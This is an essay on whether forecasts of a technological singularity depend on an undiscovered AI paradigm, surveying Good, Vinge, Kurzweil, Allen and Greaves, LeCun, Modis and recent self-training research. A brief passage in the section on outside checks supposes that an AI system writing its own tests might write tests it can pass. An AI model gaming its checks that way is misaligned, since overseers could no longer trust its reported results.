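# Do singularity hypotheses depend on an unforeseen new paradigm of AI, and is that a fair criticism?

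## What singularity hypotheses claim, and what counts as a new paradigm

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes the world so fast and so deeply that human affairs cannot continue as before. Singularity hypotheses are claims that such a point is coming, and in most of them machines far more intelligent than people bring it about. A common criticism, the new-paradigm objection, is that no existing approach to artificial intelligence (AI) leads to such machines, so every forecast of a singularity assumes a new approach, or "paradigm", that nobody has found and whose discovery nobody can date.

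Some proponents accept that a new paradigm is necessary and think there are good grounds to expect one. Others think present methods are enough. Some skeptics consider the objection irrelevant because they doubt that any kind of machine would produce runaway growth. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "singularity" and "paradigm" in several senses.

### The main versions

The oldest version of the singularity hypothesis is a single sentence in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Without mentioning intelligent machines, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

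In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also guessed that the gap between an ordinary human intellect and ultraintelligence was small, so anyone who could build a machine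 with the first could probably build one with the second for about double the cost.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modeled on brain cells. He wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design it. He would not guess at the principles behind later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would devise them. So the original argument does require a new discovery, which humans would have to make before the intelligence explosion.

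The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the word popular. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated intelligence greater than human as the essence of the thing. Without it, he thought, there would only be a "glut of technical riches". Von Neumann, in his reading, had still been thinking of normal progress. Vinge listed four routes:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
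- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected the software to be harder, with many false starts, but he did not think the decisive step had to look like a great discovery. He thought it might surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

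The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a future period, rather than an event, when technological change will be so rapid and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In this version, people merge with the machines and so do not fall behind them. Kurzweil put the date at 2045.

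Eden (2016), who had co-edited a volume of essays by proponents and critics, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of a singularity by the mid-21st century share three characteristics. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ are no longer meaningful. The second is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity, though authors disagree about which: Good's is intelligence, Kurzweil's is computation per dollar, and others use the size of the economy. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in history that people living before it cannot see past, which Eden compared to the event horizon of a black hole. The turning point might last hours or decades.

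The formula fits Good and Vinge well. It fits von Neumann's remark less well, since Ulam's report of it includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The formula does help locate disagreements. As Eden reads him, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence and rejects only discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of superintelligence need not matter more than earlier jumps in complexity. Eden also distinguishes AI becoming superintelligent from technology raising people to that level, two scenarios that the press tends to confuse. None of his three characteristics refers to a particular way of building AI, so if a singularity hypothesis depends on a new paradigm, it does so because of how its proponent expects superintelligence to arrive.

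In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects the statements. Elon Musk said so in January, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more careful and spoke of "the foothills of the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that it had started on January 1, but conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

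These speakers use the word more loosely than Good's argument would allow. Good's explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Stripe had seen a jump in business, with new sign-ups rising 50% in a year and the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubling. Clark's standard, which he drew from Vinge, was that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. That could happen without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, had left some room for this kind of dispute by distinguishing a "hard takeoff", which is over very quickly, from a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose beginning and end people may argue about.

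### Three shapes of growth

"Acceleration" can mean different things. Suppose a quantity, such as the power of the best computers, starts at 1 and doubles in the first ten years.

If growth is exponential, the quantity doubles every ten years. It gets very large but is never infinite. If growth is hyperbolic, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: ten years, then five, then two and a half. Those intervals add up to twenty years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 20. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail before then. An S-curve starts much like an exponential, then slows as it nears a ceiling, which in this example is 100.

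| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

In year 10, you can't tell the hyperbolic curve, the exponential and the S-curve apart by the size of the quantity alone. The hyperbolic curve soon becomes easy to recognize, but the exponential and the S-curve are still hard to distinguish in year 20, even though they end up more than tenfold apart.

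Authors are not always careful about which shape they mean. Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates will stay mathematically finite and will only look like a rupture to people living through them. Yet his parable for exponential growth describes lily pads that double every few days until they cover a lake. Their growth has to stop when the lake is full, so it strictly follows an S-curve. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he also expected each generation of minds to create the next "on a still-shorter time scale", which is the hyperbolic pattern if the gains per generation do not shrink. Good gave no growth rate.

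### From Kuhn's paradigms to AI's

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is a single piece of work that later researchers take as their model, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. The philosopher Margaret Masterman complained that Kuhn had used the word in many different ways, and he wrote a postscript in 1970 partly to answer her.

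For forecasting, Kuhn's most important distinction is between puzzle-solving and revolution. Scientists working within a paradigm solve puzzles with familiar methods, a competent person has a reasonable chance of success, and results accumulate. A revolution comes when persistent anomalies have shaken confidence in the old framework, and scientists have no rule for choosing its replacement. Forecasters therefore have some basis for predicting progress in AI if it needs only more puzzle-solving, but that basis is much less clear if it needs a revolution.

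In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) applied Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to engineering. A technological paradigm is roughly a model of some technology together with the problems that engineers working on it think worth solving. With the microprocessor, those problems were how to raise computing capacity and shrink the parts. Steady progress on such problems is a technological trajectory, and one paradigm can have several. Dosi's version suits AI better than Kuhn's because AI has advanced more by building things that work than by agreeing on a theory. In Dosi's terms, trend extrapolation (extending a measured rate of past progress into the future) follows a trajectory, and the new-paradigm objection is that this trajectory stops short of the goal.

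People in AI use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn or Dosi. It can mean neural networks in general, as opposed to programs that follow hand-written rules, or one family of networks, or a training recipe that is a few months old. Kurzweil used "paradigm shift" for any change of fundamental technical approach, and he thought the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade. New paradigms are routine in this sense, and he based part of his case on their succession.

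### A ladder of novelty

It is easier to ask how much of the present method a given step would replace. Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs): neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and now also by trial and error on tasks. LLMs are one product of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers by adjusting their connections, a little at a time, so as to reduce the error in their output. Deep learning, in turn, is only one way to make a neural network learn. That gives a ladder with four rungs, from the least novel step to the most:

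1. A new training technique within LLMs. The network still starts by learning from text, and developers add or change a stage of its training. A redesign of the network's internal wiring belongs here too, as long as the result is still an LLM.
2. A successor to the LLM within deep learning. An example would be a network that learns mainly from video, or from acting in a simulated world, and for which language is secondary.
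3. A successor to deep learning. The machine is still a neural network, but it learns in some other way.
4. Something outside neural networks altogether, such as a program that reasons with explicit symbols and logical rules, as much early AI did.

Good's own proposal belongs on the third rung. In Good's design, each artificial connection would have one of a fixed set of strengths. A connection that had contributed to a success would have a small chance of moving up one step, and one that had not been used for a while would have a small chance of moving down. This neural network would learn from experience, but it is not deep learning, because it does not calculate which adjustments would reduce the error. Good correctly predicted that large neural networks would matter, but was much less accurate about how people would train them.

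People disagreed about whether o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, was a new paradigm. It was an LLM with an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. In this stage it was trained on problems and learned to write out a long chain of working before it answered. Its scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. Many researchers called this a new paradigm, because until then developers had mostly improved LLMs by making them larger and training them on more text. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning for AI, said that calling o1 an LLM was about as accurate as calling AlphaGo a convolutional network. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, combined such networks with a search through possible moves. OpenAI, however, titled its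 announcement "Learning to Reason with LLMs", and one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, described o1 as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning.

The two camps largely agreed about what OpenAI had built. o1 is on the lowest rung of the ladder. In Dosi's vocabulary, it looks like a second trajectory inside an existing paradigm, with computing time per answer as the new thing to increase. But ordinary usage also allows calling it a new paradigm, and the force of the new-paradigm objection depends on which definition is used. If o1 counts, a company produced a new paradigm through its normal work, so it is not very strange for a forecast to depend on another one. If only the third or fourth rung counts, the forecast depends on a much bigger assumption, but the critic also has to show that LLMs and everything else within deep learning will fall short.

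## The objection: a singularity needs a discovery no one can schedule

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. They thought a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming".

Their reason was that a superhuman machine needs software as well as faster hardware, and they thought nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of how thinking works. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists three routes to that software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them to succeed by 2045.

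### The complexity brake

They argued that what they called the complexity brake slows progress toward understanding the brain. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories. The brain is especially difficult because evolution has shaped each of its structures for its own job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. What researchers learn about one brain circuit may therefore not carry over to the next. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks that cancer research and macroeconomics have faced the same problem.

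Within days of the article, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that copying a brain could get around the brake, because scanning already lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection, arguing that a full diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*). You also need to know how the parts behave, and neuroscience lacks that knowledge of the brain.

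The remaining route is to build a mind from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from doing this and subject to the same brake. This part of their argument has aged worst, because this route produced LLMs that write code and pass the bar exam, and their developers did not first work out how human cognition works. An ultraintelligent machine may still require a deep science of the mind, but developers have managed without one to do much that looked out of reach in 2011.

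AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves's case for the brake gives no comparable figures for progress in brain science or AI. Slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves show that researchers will miss a particular year. One of Kling's readers added that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. In Kuhn's terms, the brake slows puzzle-solving within a paradigm, and a new paradigm can sometimes remove it.

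Allen and Greaves wrote that important conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted" and that new paradigms sometimes sweep through a field. This is a different argument from the complexity brake, and the two are in tension. If progress is slow and getting slower, a forecaster can say with some confidence that the singularity is far off, but if breakthroughs are irregular, one might come next year. That irregularity counts equally against Kurzweil's date and the forecast of "a very long time coming".

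### The argument as premises

Most of the objection survives without the brain science. In general form it runs:

1. Present methods cannot produce the AI that a singularity requires, however far developers scale them up.
2. So a singularity requires a new paradigm.
3. Nobody has evidence from which to date the arrival of a new paradigm.
4. So forecasts of a singularity are unsupported.

A proponent who grants premise 1 can hardly reject premise 2. If a singularity requires AI of a certain power and no present method can produce it, any method that does will be new. Even if an LLM invents that more powerful AI, the new paradigm is still necessary. A proponent could also fall back on one of Vinge's routes that bypass AI, such as biological improvement of the human intellect, but those depend on inventions in biology whose timing is no easier to predict.

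The inference requires the same boundary between "present" and "new" paradigms throughout, so a critic cannot use a loose meaning of "new paradigm" in premise 1 and a strict one in premise 3. If every new training recipe counts as a new paradigm, premise 1 is easy to believe but premise 3 is false. If only a successor to deep learning counts, premise 3 is plausible but premise 1 is hard to establish.

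The argument for premise 3 is that a forecaster has to know what work remains. An engineer can estimate when a bridge will open because the remaining tasks are known and other engineers have done similar ones, but nobody can list the remaining tasks for a paradigm that nobody has thought of. Proponents have answers to this. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was criticizing. The book's case rests partly on the regular succession of paradigms.

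The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because an unsupported forecast can still turn out to be right. And if nobody can predict when the new paradigm will arrive, the claim that it will take a century is unsupported too.

### Four charges that are easy to confuse

Critics often conflate four complaints: that a singularity is impossible, that its predicted date is unsupported, that its proponents hide an assumption, and that no one can test the claim. Each complaint needs different evidence, and one can apply to a proponent's argument even if the others don't.

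The premises above do not support the claim that a singularity is impossible. They allow that a new paradigm may arrive, and Allen and Greaves accepted that it might. The writer Ramez Naam does too. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he is sure that people can build minds in something other than a brain, because brains are only matter. He expects this to be harder than many forecasters think, and he would not call the result a singularity, since he sees no point at which growth becomes vertical. To show that a singularity is impossible, a critic would have to identify a barrier that stops every method, including those nobody has invented.

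The premises support only the complaint about dates. Vinge is a clear example, because he took his dates largely from hardware trends. If the software needs a new paradigm, those trends predict only when the hardware will be ready.

Whether the assumption is hidden depends on the proponent. Good said openly that his machine would first require new science, and Demis Hassabis has been just as open. In January 2026, Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive capabilities of people, might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He also put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. Although he is open about needing breakthroughs,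 a critic can still ask how he arrived at that figure.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, best expressed the charge that the claim is untestable when he joked that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". His *In the Year 9595* describes a conference on the singularity at which a computer scientist could not get a small swarm of robots to work. The joke is fair to a forecaster who moves the date whenever it comes near, but it is unfair to Good, whose forecast had a fixed end date. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his forecast. Vinge's forecast can be tested in the same way when its range ends in 2030.

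Proponents can therefore make their claim testable by naming a year, but then they have to defend that year. If they say only that a singularity will come "some day", they need no evidence about timing, but no number of years without one can refute the claim.

### LeCun's case against language models

Allen and Greaves thought the missing discovery was in neuroscience. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it concerns how machines learn about the physical world. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to LLMs. In an April 2026 lecture, he called the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

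LeCun's central idea is the world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action it imagines taking, and predicts the resulting state. Such a system can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking any of them. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and he considers choosing actions without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous.

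LeCun thinks LLMs succeed because language is easy. A sentence is made of words from a fixed list, and a network can learn to assign a probability to each possible next word. The physical world is much less predictable. His evidence is that AI can pass the bar exam, but nobody has built a household robot or a car that drives itself under all conditions. In Seoul in October 2026, he added that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: next-generation AI must understand the real world"). The teenager has also spent some sixteen years watching objects move, so the comparison is less lopsided than it sounds, but LeCun would probably reply that AI lacks this kind of learning.

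LeCun thinks that training a network on video instead of text, and having it predict the next frame, fails too, because most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable. In a video of a car passing a tree, a useful model should predict where the car will be in a second without spending effort on how each leaf moves. A system that has to fill in every pixel can only make up the leaves' movement. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA network turns the video into abstract descriptions and predicts later ones from earlier ones, discarding details it cannot predict. LeCun said his company's video models can already flag physically impossible events.

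He does not think data will run short. All the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and he estimated that a child's visual cortex receives about as much in four years, or somewhat under two megabytes per waking second. Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision is usually almost the same as the next, but the estimate shows that text is not the only large source of training data.

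LeCun proposes a successor to the LLM within deep learning, which is a much smaller step than the science of cognition that Allen and Greaves asked for. He accepts part of the objection, that present methods will fall short and a new paradigm is necessary, but he does not think the paradigm is unforeseen, because he is building it. At Brown he gave a loose timetable, saying that at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, though not there yet. He added that for 70 years AI has been harder than people thought.

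LeCun also complains that everyone in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench". If he is right, LLMs are taking money and talent that might otherwise go into finding a successor, and past rates of discovery may be a poor guide to when one will be found.

LeCun's argument is strongest against Good's full definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because that definition includes intellectual activities such as designing a factory or a laboratory instrument, which require a grasp of how physical things behave. It is weaker against the idea that AI could speed up AI research. Much of that research is mathematics and programming, and 凤凰网 reports that LeCun grants that LLMs do well at both. If skill in those two areas is enough to automate most of the research, LLMs could help invent the world models that LeCun says they lack. Kahn reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted at Davos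 that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two.

### What an LLM can learn from its own output

A more technical argument for premise 1 concerns the feedback loop in which each LLM writes the text used to train its successor. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this loop has no source of improvement, even though LLMs can write unlimited amounts of text.

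The argument begins with what training does. An LLM gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Call the current model's probabilities Q. Now train a successor, R, on text that the current model has written, and penalize it whenever it gives a low probability to what comes next. Its average penalty is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The term H(Q) measures how unpredictable the current model's text is, and it does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor's probabilities differ from the current model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q. The penalty is therefore lowest when the successor is an exact copy, so perfect training on the model's own output would reproduce the same model.

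Real training uses a limited sample, which makes matters worse. Zenil and colleagues take a simple case in which each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. They measure diversity as the chance that two random draws differ. Expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. If ten outcomes start out equally likely, diversity is 0.9, and with 100 samples per generation it falls to about 0.33 on average after 100 generations. Rare outcomes disappear by chance and do not return, which is one form of model collapse.

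Even a little outside information changes the result. Suppose that in each generation a fraction of the new model comes from a fixed outside source and the rest from the old model. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink toward zero, but the original error still disappears in the long run. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The error disappears if the sum of the fractions grows without limit; otherwise, some of it remains. This mathematics therefore does not imply that AI must decay once most of the text online is machine-written.

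Zenil and colleagues illustrate the point with a small experiment. They chose 48 hidden rules from a library of 11,250. Each rule generates a string of zeros and ones. They gave a program the first eight digits of a string, followed by 14 rounds of learning. In one version, the program added its own guesses to its evidence. In another, it received the true value of a digit at a random position in each round. In the third, it requested the digit it was least certain about.

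| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later digits | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Its own guesses | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| True digits at random positions | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| True digits that it chose | 1.000 | 100% |

Random guessing would score about 0.5. All three versions stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so a program that checked only its own consistency could not have distinguished success from failure.

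The outcome was nearly inevitable, though, because the program that reused its own guesses never received any new information about the hidden rule. The others did, and they needed little of it. If the rules were evenly spread, eight digits would leave about 44 candidates, and five or six more well-chosen digits would identify the right one. The experiment also contains no LLM. It illustrates the argument clearly but adds little evidence about how far any real system can go.

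Zenil and colleagues' second argument is about scaling. Solomonoff induction is an ideal prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but some researchers have argued that training an LLM approximates it. If they were right, scaling might bring LLMs steadily closer to an ideal predictor without a new paradigm.

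To test this, Zenil and colleagues gave 26 versions of LLMs sequences of digits and compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit only from how often it has appeared. A mixture of methods that gives this code a tenth of its weight always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the code's probability. It can therefore never fall more than 3.32 bits behind, where each bit halves the probability. After 24 digits of the sequence that suited it least, the best LLM was 4.5 bits behind and the median one was 36.5 bits behind. The median LLM thus gave the actual sequence a probability about 100 billion times smaller than the simple code did.

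The models were fairly small, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On longer sequences, three of them stopped falling further behind, as a mixture that gave the simple code less weight would. The result still weakens one argument that scaling is enough, but it does not show that scaling is insufficient. People are not ideal predictors, so a machine does not have to be one to outdo them.

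### The reply from outside checks

The obvious reply to the self-training argument is that AI companies do not train their leading models in a closed loop. When an LLM writes a program, a computer can run it to check whether it passes its tests. When an LLM writes a proof, a proof checker can accept or reject each step. Developers can then reward the model for what worked. The model may produce almost all the training material, but the feedback on whether it worked comes from outside the model. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves work the same way. They generate every game, and the rules determine who has won.

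Zenil and colleagues accept all of this. They also write that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, two of the leading AI systems of 2026, are no longer purely statistical LLMs. They think a singularity needs "symbolic model synthesis", the ability to build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and test them against something independent. A neural network that learned to do this would qualify. So their argument does not require a new paradigm in any demanding sense, even though the paper's subtitle says that a singularity is not near without symbolic model synthesis. Developers might supply it by adding a stage to the training of an LLM, a change on the lowest rung of the ladder.

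A difficulty remains where no good check exists. The rules of Go never change, but an intelligence explosion would take AI into new fields, where someone has to decide what counts as success. If the AI system also writes the tests, it may start writing tests it can pass. Using a second LLM as the judge may not help much. Zenil and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to depart from their simple benchmark in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.47, against 0.29 for models from different families. They call the finding exploratory, but it suggests a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

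Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. For nearly a decade he campaigned for AI that builds explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written in September, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that OpenAI's new system built such models. The evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different software setup around the model, and it outperformed people on 96% of the levels. While playing, it wrote compact notes on the state of the game and what each control did.

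This counts, at least in small artificial worlds, against LeCun's broad statement that such systems cannot predict the results of their actions. Its effect on the new-paradigm objection is less clear. If symbolic world models were the missing paradigm, a company has now produced at least a version of them in the ordinary course of business, and critics who thought the breakthrough was not yet in sight were wrong. If Astra is still an LLM with better training, this ability did not require a new paradigm. Marcus complains that OpenAI has published too little about how the system works, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right.

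He does not accept that Astra is AGI. He wants to know how robust the ability is, and he expects it to work best where a computer can verify the answer and to fail often in open-ended tasks. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can measure whether a code change makes a program faster, or whether a training method lowers a model's error. It has no comparable test for whether a research direction is worth two years of effort, and the search for a new paradigm depends heavily on such judgments.

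## The reply that a new paradigm is needed and can be expected

A proponent can accept that a singularity requires a new paradigm and still reject premise 3, which holds that nobody has evidence of when one will arrive. Kurzweil and the blogger Scott Alexander estimate the wait for the next paradigm from the record of earlier ones, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the critics that nobody knows when the new paradigm will come, but he thinks superintelligence could follow within two years once the right idea starts to look promising.

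### Kurzweil's chain of paradigms

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five hardware paradigms: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits (chips). Each paradigm improved until engineers had exhausted its method, and then another took over. Speed per dollar grew at an increasing rate throughout, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

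Kurzweil called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and explained it by feedback. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, but the sequence as a whole grows exponentially or faster. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was only the fifth paradigm. He expected it to end by 2019 and something else to "pick up the pace". On this view, the need for a new paradigm is no objection to a forecast, because long forecasts in computing have always required one.

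Allen and Greaves cited only this essay of Kurzweil's, as he noted in his 2011 answer to them, *Kurzweil responds*. Two arguments from his 2005 book bear on their complexity brake. The first is that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) put the information in the human genome at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, about a billionth of the complexity of the brain, so evolution cannot have designed every circuit separately. He expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years and then build them into computers.

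The second argument is that software improves quickly too. Kurzweil gave an example in his reply to the physicist Theodore Modis, printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

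Neither argument gives much reason to expect a new paradigm of AI by a particular date. A small genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but people may still need a very long time to find that design. Kurzweil's twenty-year forecast period ended in 2026, and neuroscientists still do not have a working account of most brain regions. The planning example shows large gains on a problem that people already knew how to solve, and such gains are puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense.

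Progress in hardware also differs from progress in AI. Relays and chips both perform calculations, so Kurzweil could measure them on the same scale, and each new paradigm only had to do the same job more cheaply. The new paradigm in the objection has to do something that no existing method can do at any price. According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves held that AI is not a field with reliably exponential progress. A steady rise in calculations per dollar does not refute that claim.

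Kurzweil partly accepted this. In 2006, he wrote that before extending an exponential, you have to make sure the paradigms needed to continue it are available and will not level off. For hardware, he could name three-dimensional circuits as the successor years in advance. For AI, his main candidate was reverse-engineering the brain, but the field advanced by training large networks on text. His test seems hard to apply to AI, since he correctly expected a new approach but was mostly wrong about which one.

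By Kurzweil's count, a new computing paradigm had taken over at least four times. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes Laplace's rule of succession as a general way to estimate a probability from past successes. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so four successes in four attempts give a 5/6 chance that the next takeover happens too. But Kurzweil chose computing because it had kept improving, and a fair sample would also have to include technologies that stopped improving in some important way. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, since the supersonic Concorde never replaced ordinary jets.

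### Modis and the larger S-curve

Modis, a forecaster, reviewed Kurzweil's book for a journal and discussed it again in a longer chapter. He agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he thinks the sequence of paradigms also follows one.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, used the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow. The rate of growth is αX(1 − X/M), where X is the quantity, M is its ceiling and α is a constant. The term in brackets is close to 1 while X is far below M and shrinks to zero as X approaches M, which gives the curve its S shape. Modis argued that small S-curves often add up to a large one with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

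Kurzweil replied that he had discussed the ultimate limits himself. On his reading of the physics, computing could still improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it had since it began. So he and Modis both accept that there is a ceiling but disagree about its height. In a comment on the same chapter, Vinge said that what matters for a singularity is how much computing power and software are enough to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. An S-curve rules out infinite growth, but if its ceiling is well above human intelligence, a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen before the curve levels off.

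Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from what Kurzweil called the "knee" of the curve, the point where exponential growth starts to look explosive. He first showed that an exponential has no such point. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) draws the same curve on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil conceded the mathematical point that year in a reply to another critic, Kevin Kelly, but explained that he meant the point at which a technology becomes big enough to change society. For example, when the early internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the doubling from 10 million mattered much more to everyone else.

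Modis then used this loosely defined knee to estimate how much further a technology could grow. From US oil production, world population and transistor counts, he judged that the knee came at 7% to 13% of the final ceiling, so a technology at its knee could grow at most about fourteenfold. His earlier review had allowed a factor of up to 100. By that estimate, computers would never reach 10²⁵ operations per second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond. But if the knee's position depends on how the graph is drawn, so does the estimated ceiling. For transistors, Modis had also partly assumed his answer, because he took the ceiling from Gordon Moore's guess that three more generations of chips remained.

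S-curves are hard to use for forecasting because early data barely constrain the ceiling. Modis got a ceiling of about 9 billion people when he fitted one to world population in the twentieth century, but 1.75 trillion when he fitted one to population since the time of Christ. He also wrote in 2012 that internet use in the United States had already peaked at 72% of the population, and forecast that use outside the US and the European Union would rise from 18% to only 33% within ten years. About nine in ten Americans are now online, as are well over half of the people outside the US and the EU.

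### The hand-picked milestones

Modis is more convincing about Kurzweil's other evidence for acceleration, a chart of turning points from the Big Bang to the internet. The turning points get closer together toward the present, and Kurzweil presented them as coming from 15 independent sources. Modis had collected the data himself. According to his review, one list was his own guesses, another came without dates, so he filled them in, and a third came from a biology professor's homework assignment. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average of 13 of the others.

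Modis also suspected that the crowding might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones and therefore count more of them. An acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, but Modis doubted anyone would think so in a thousand years.

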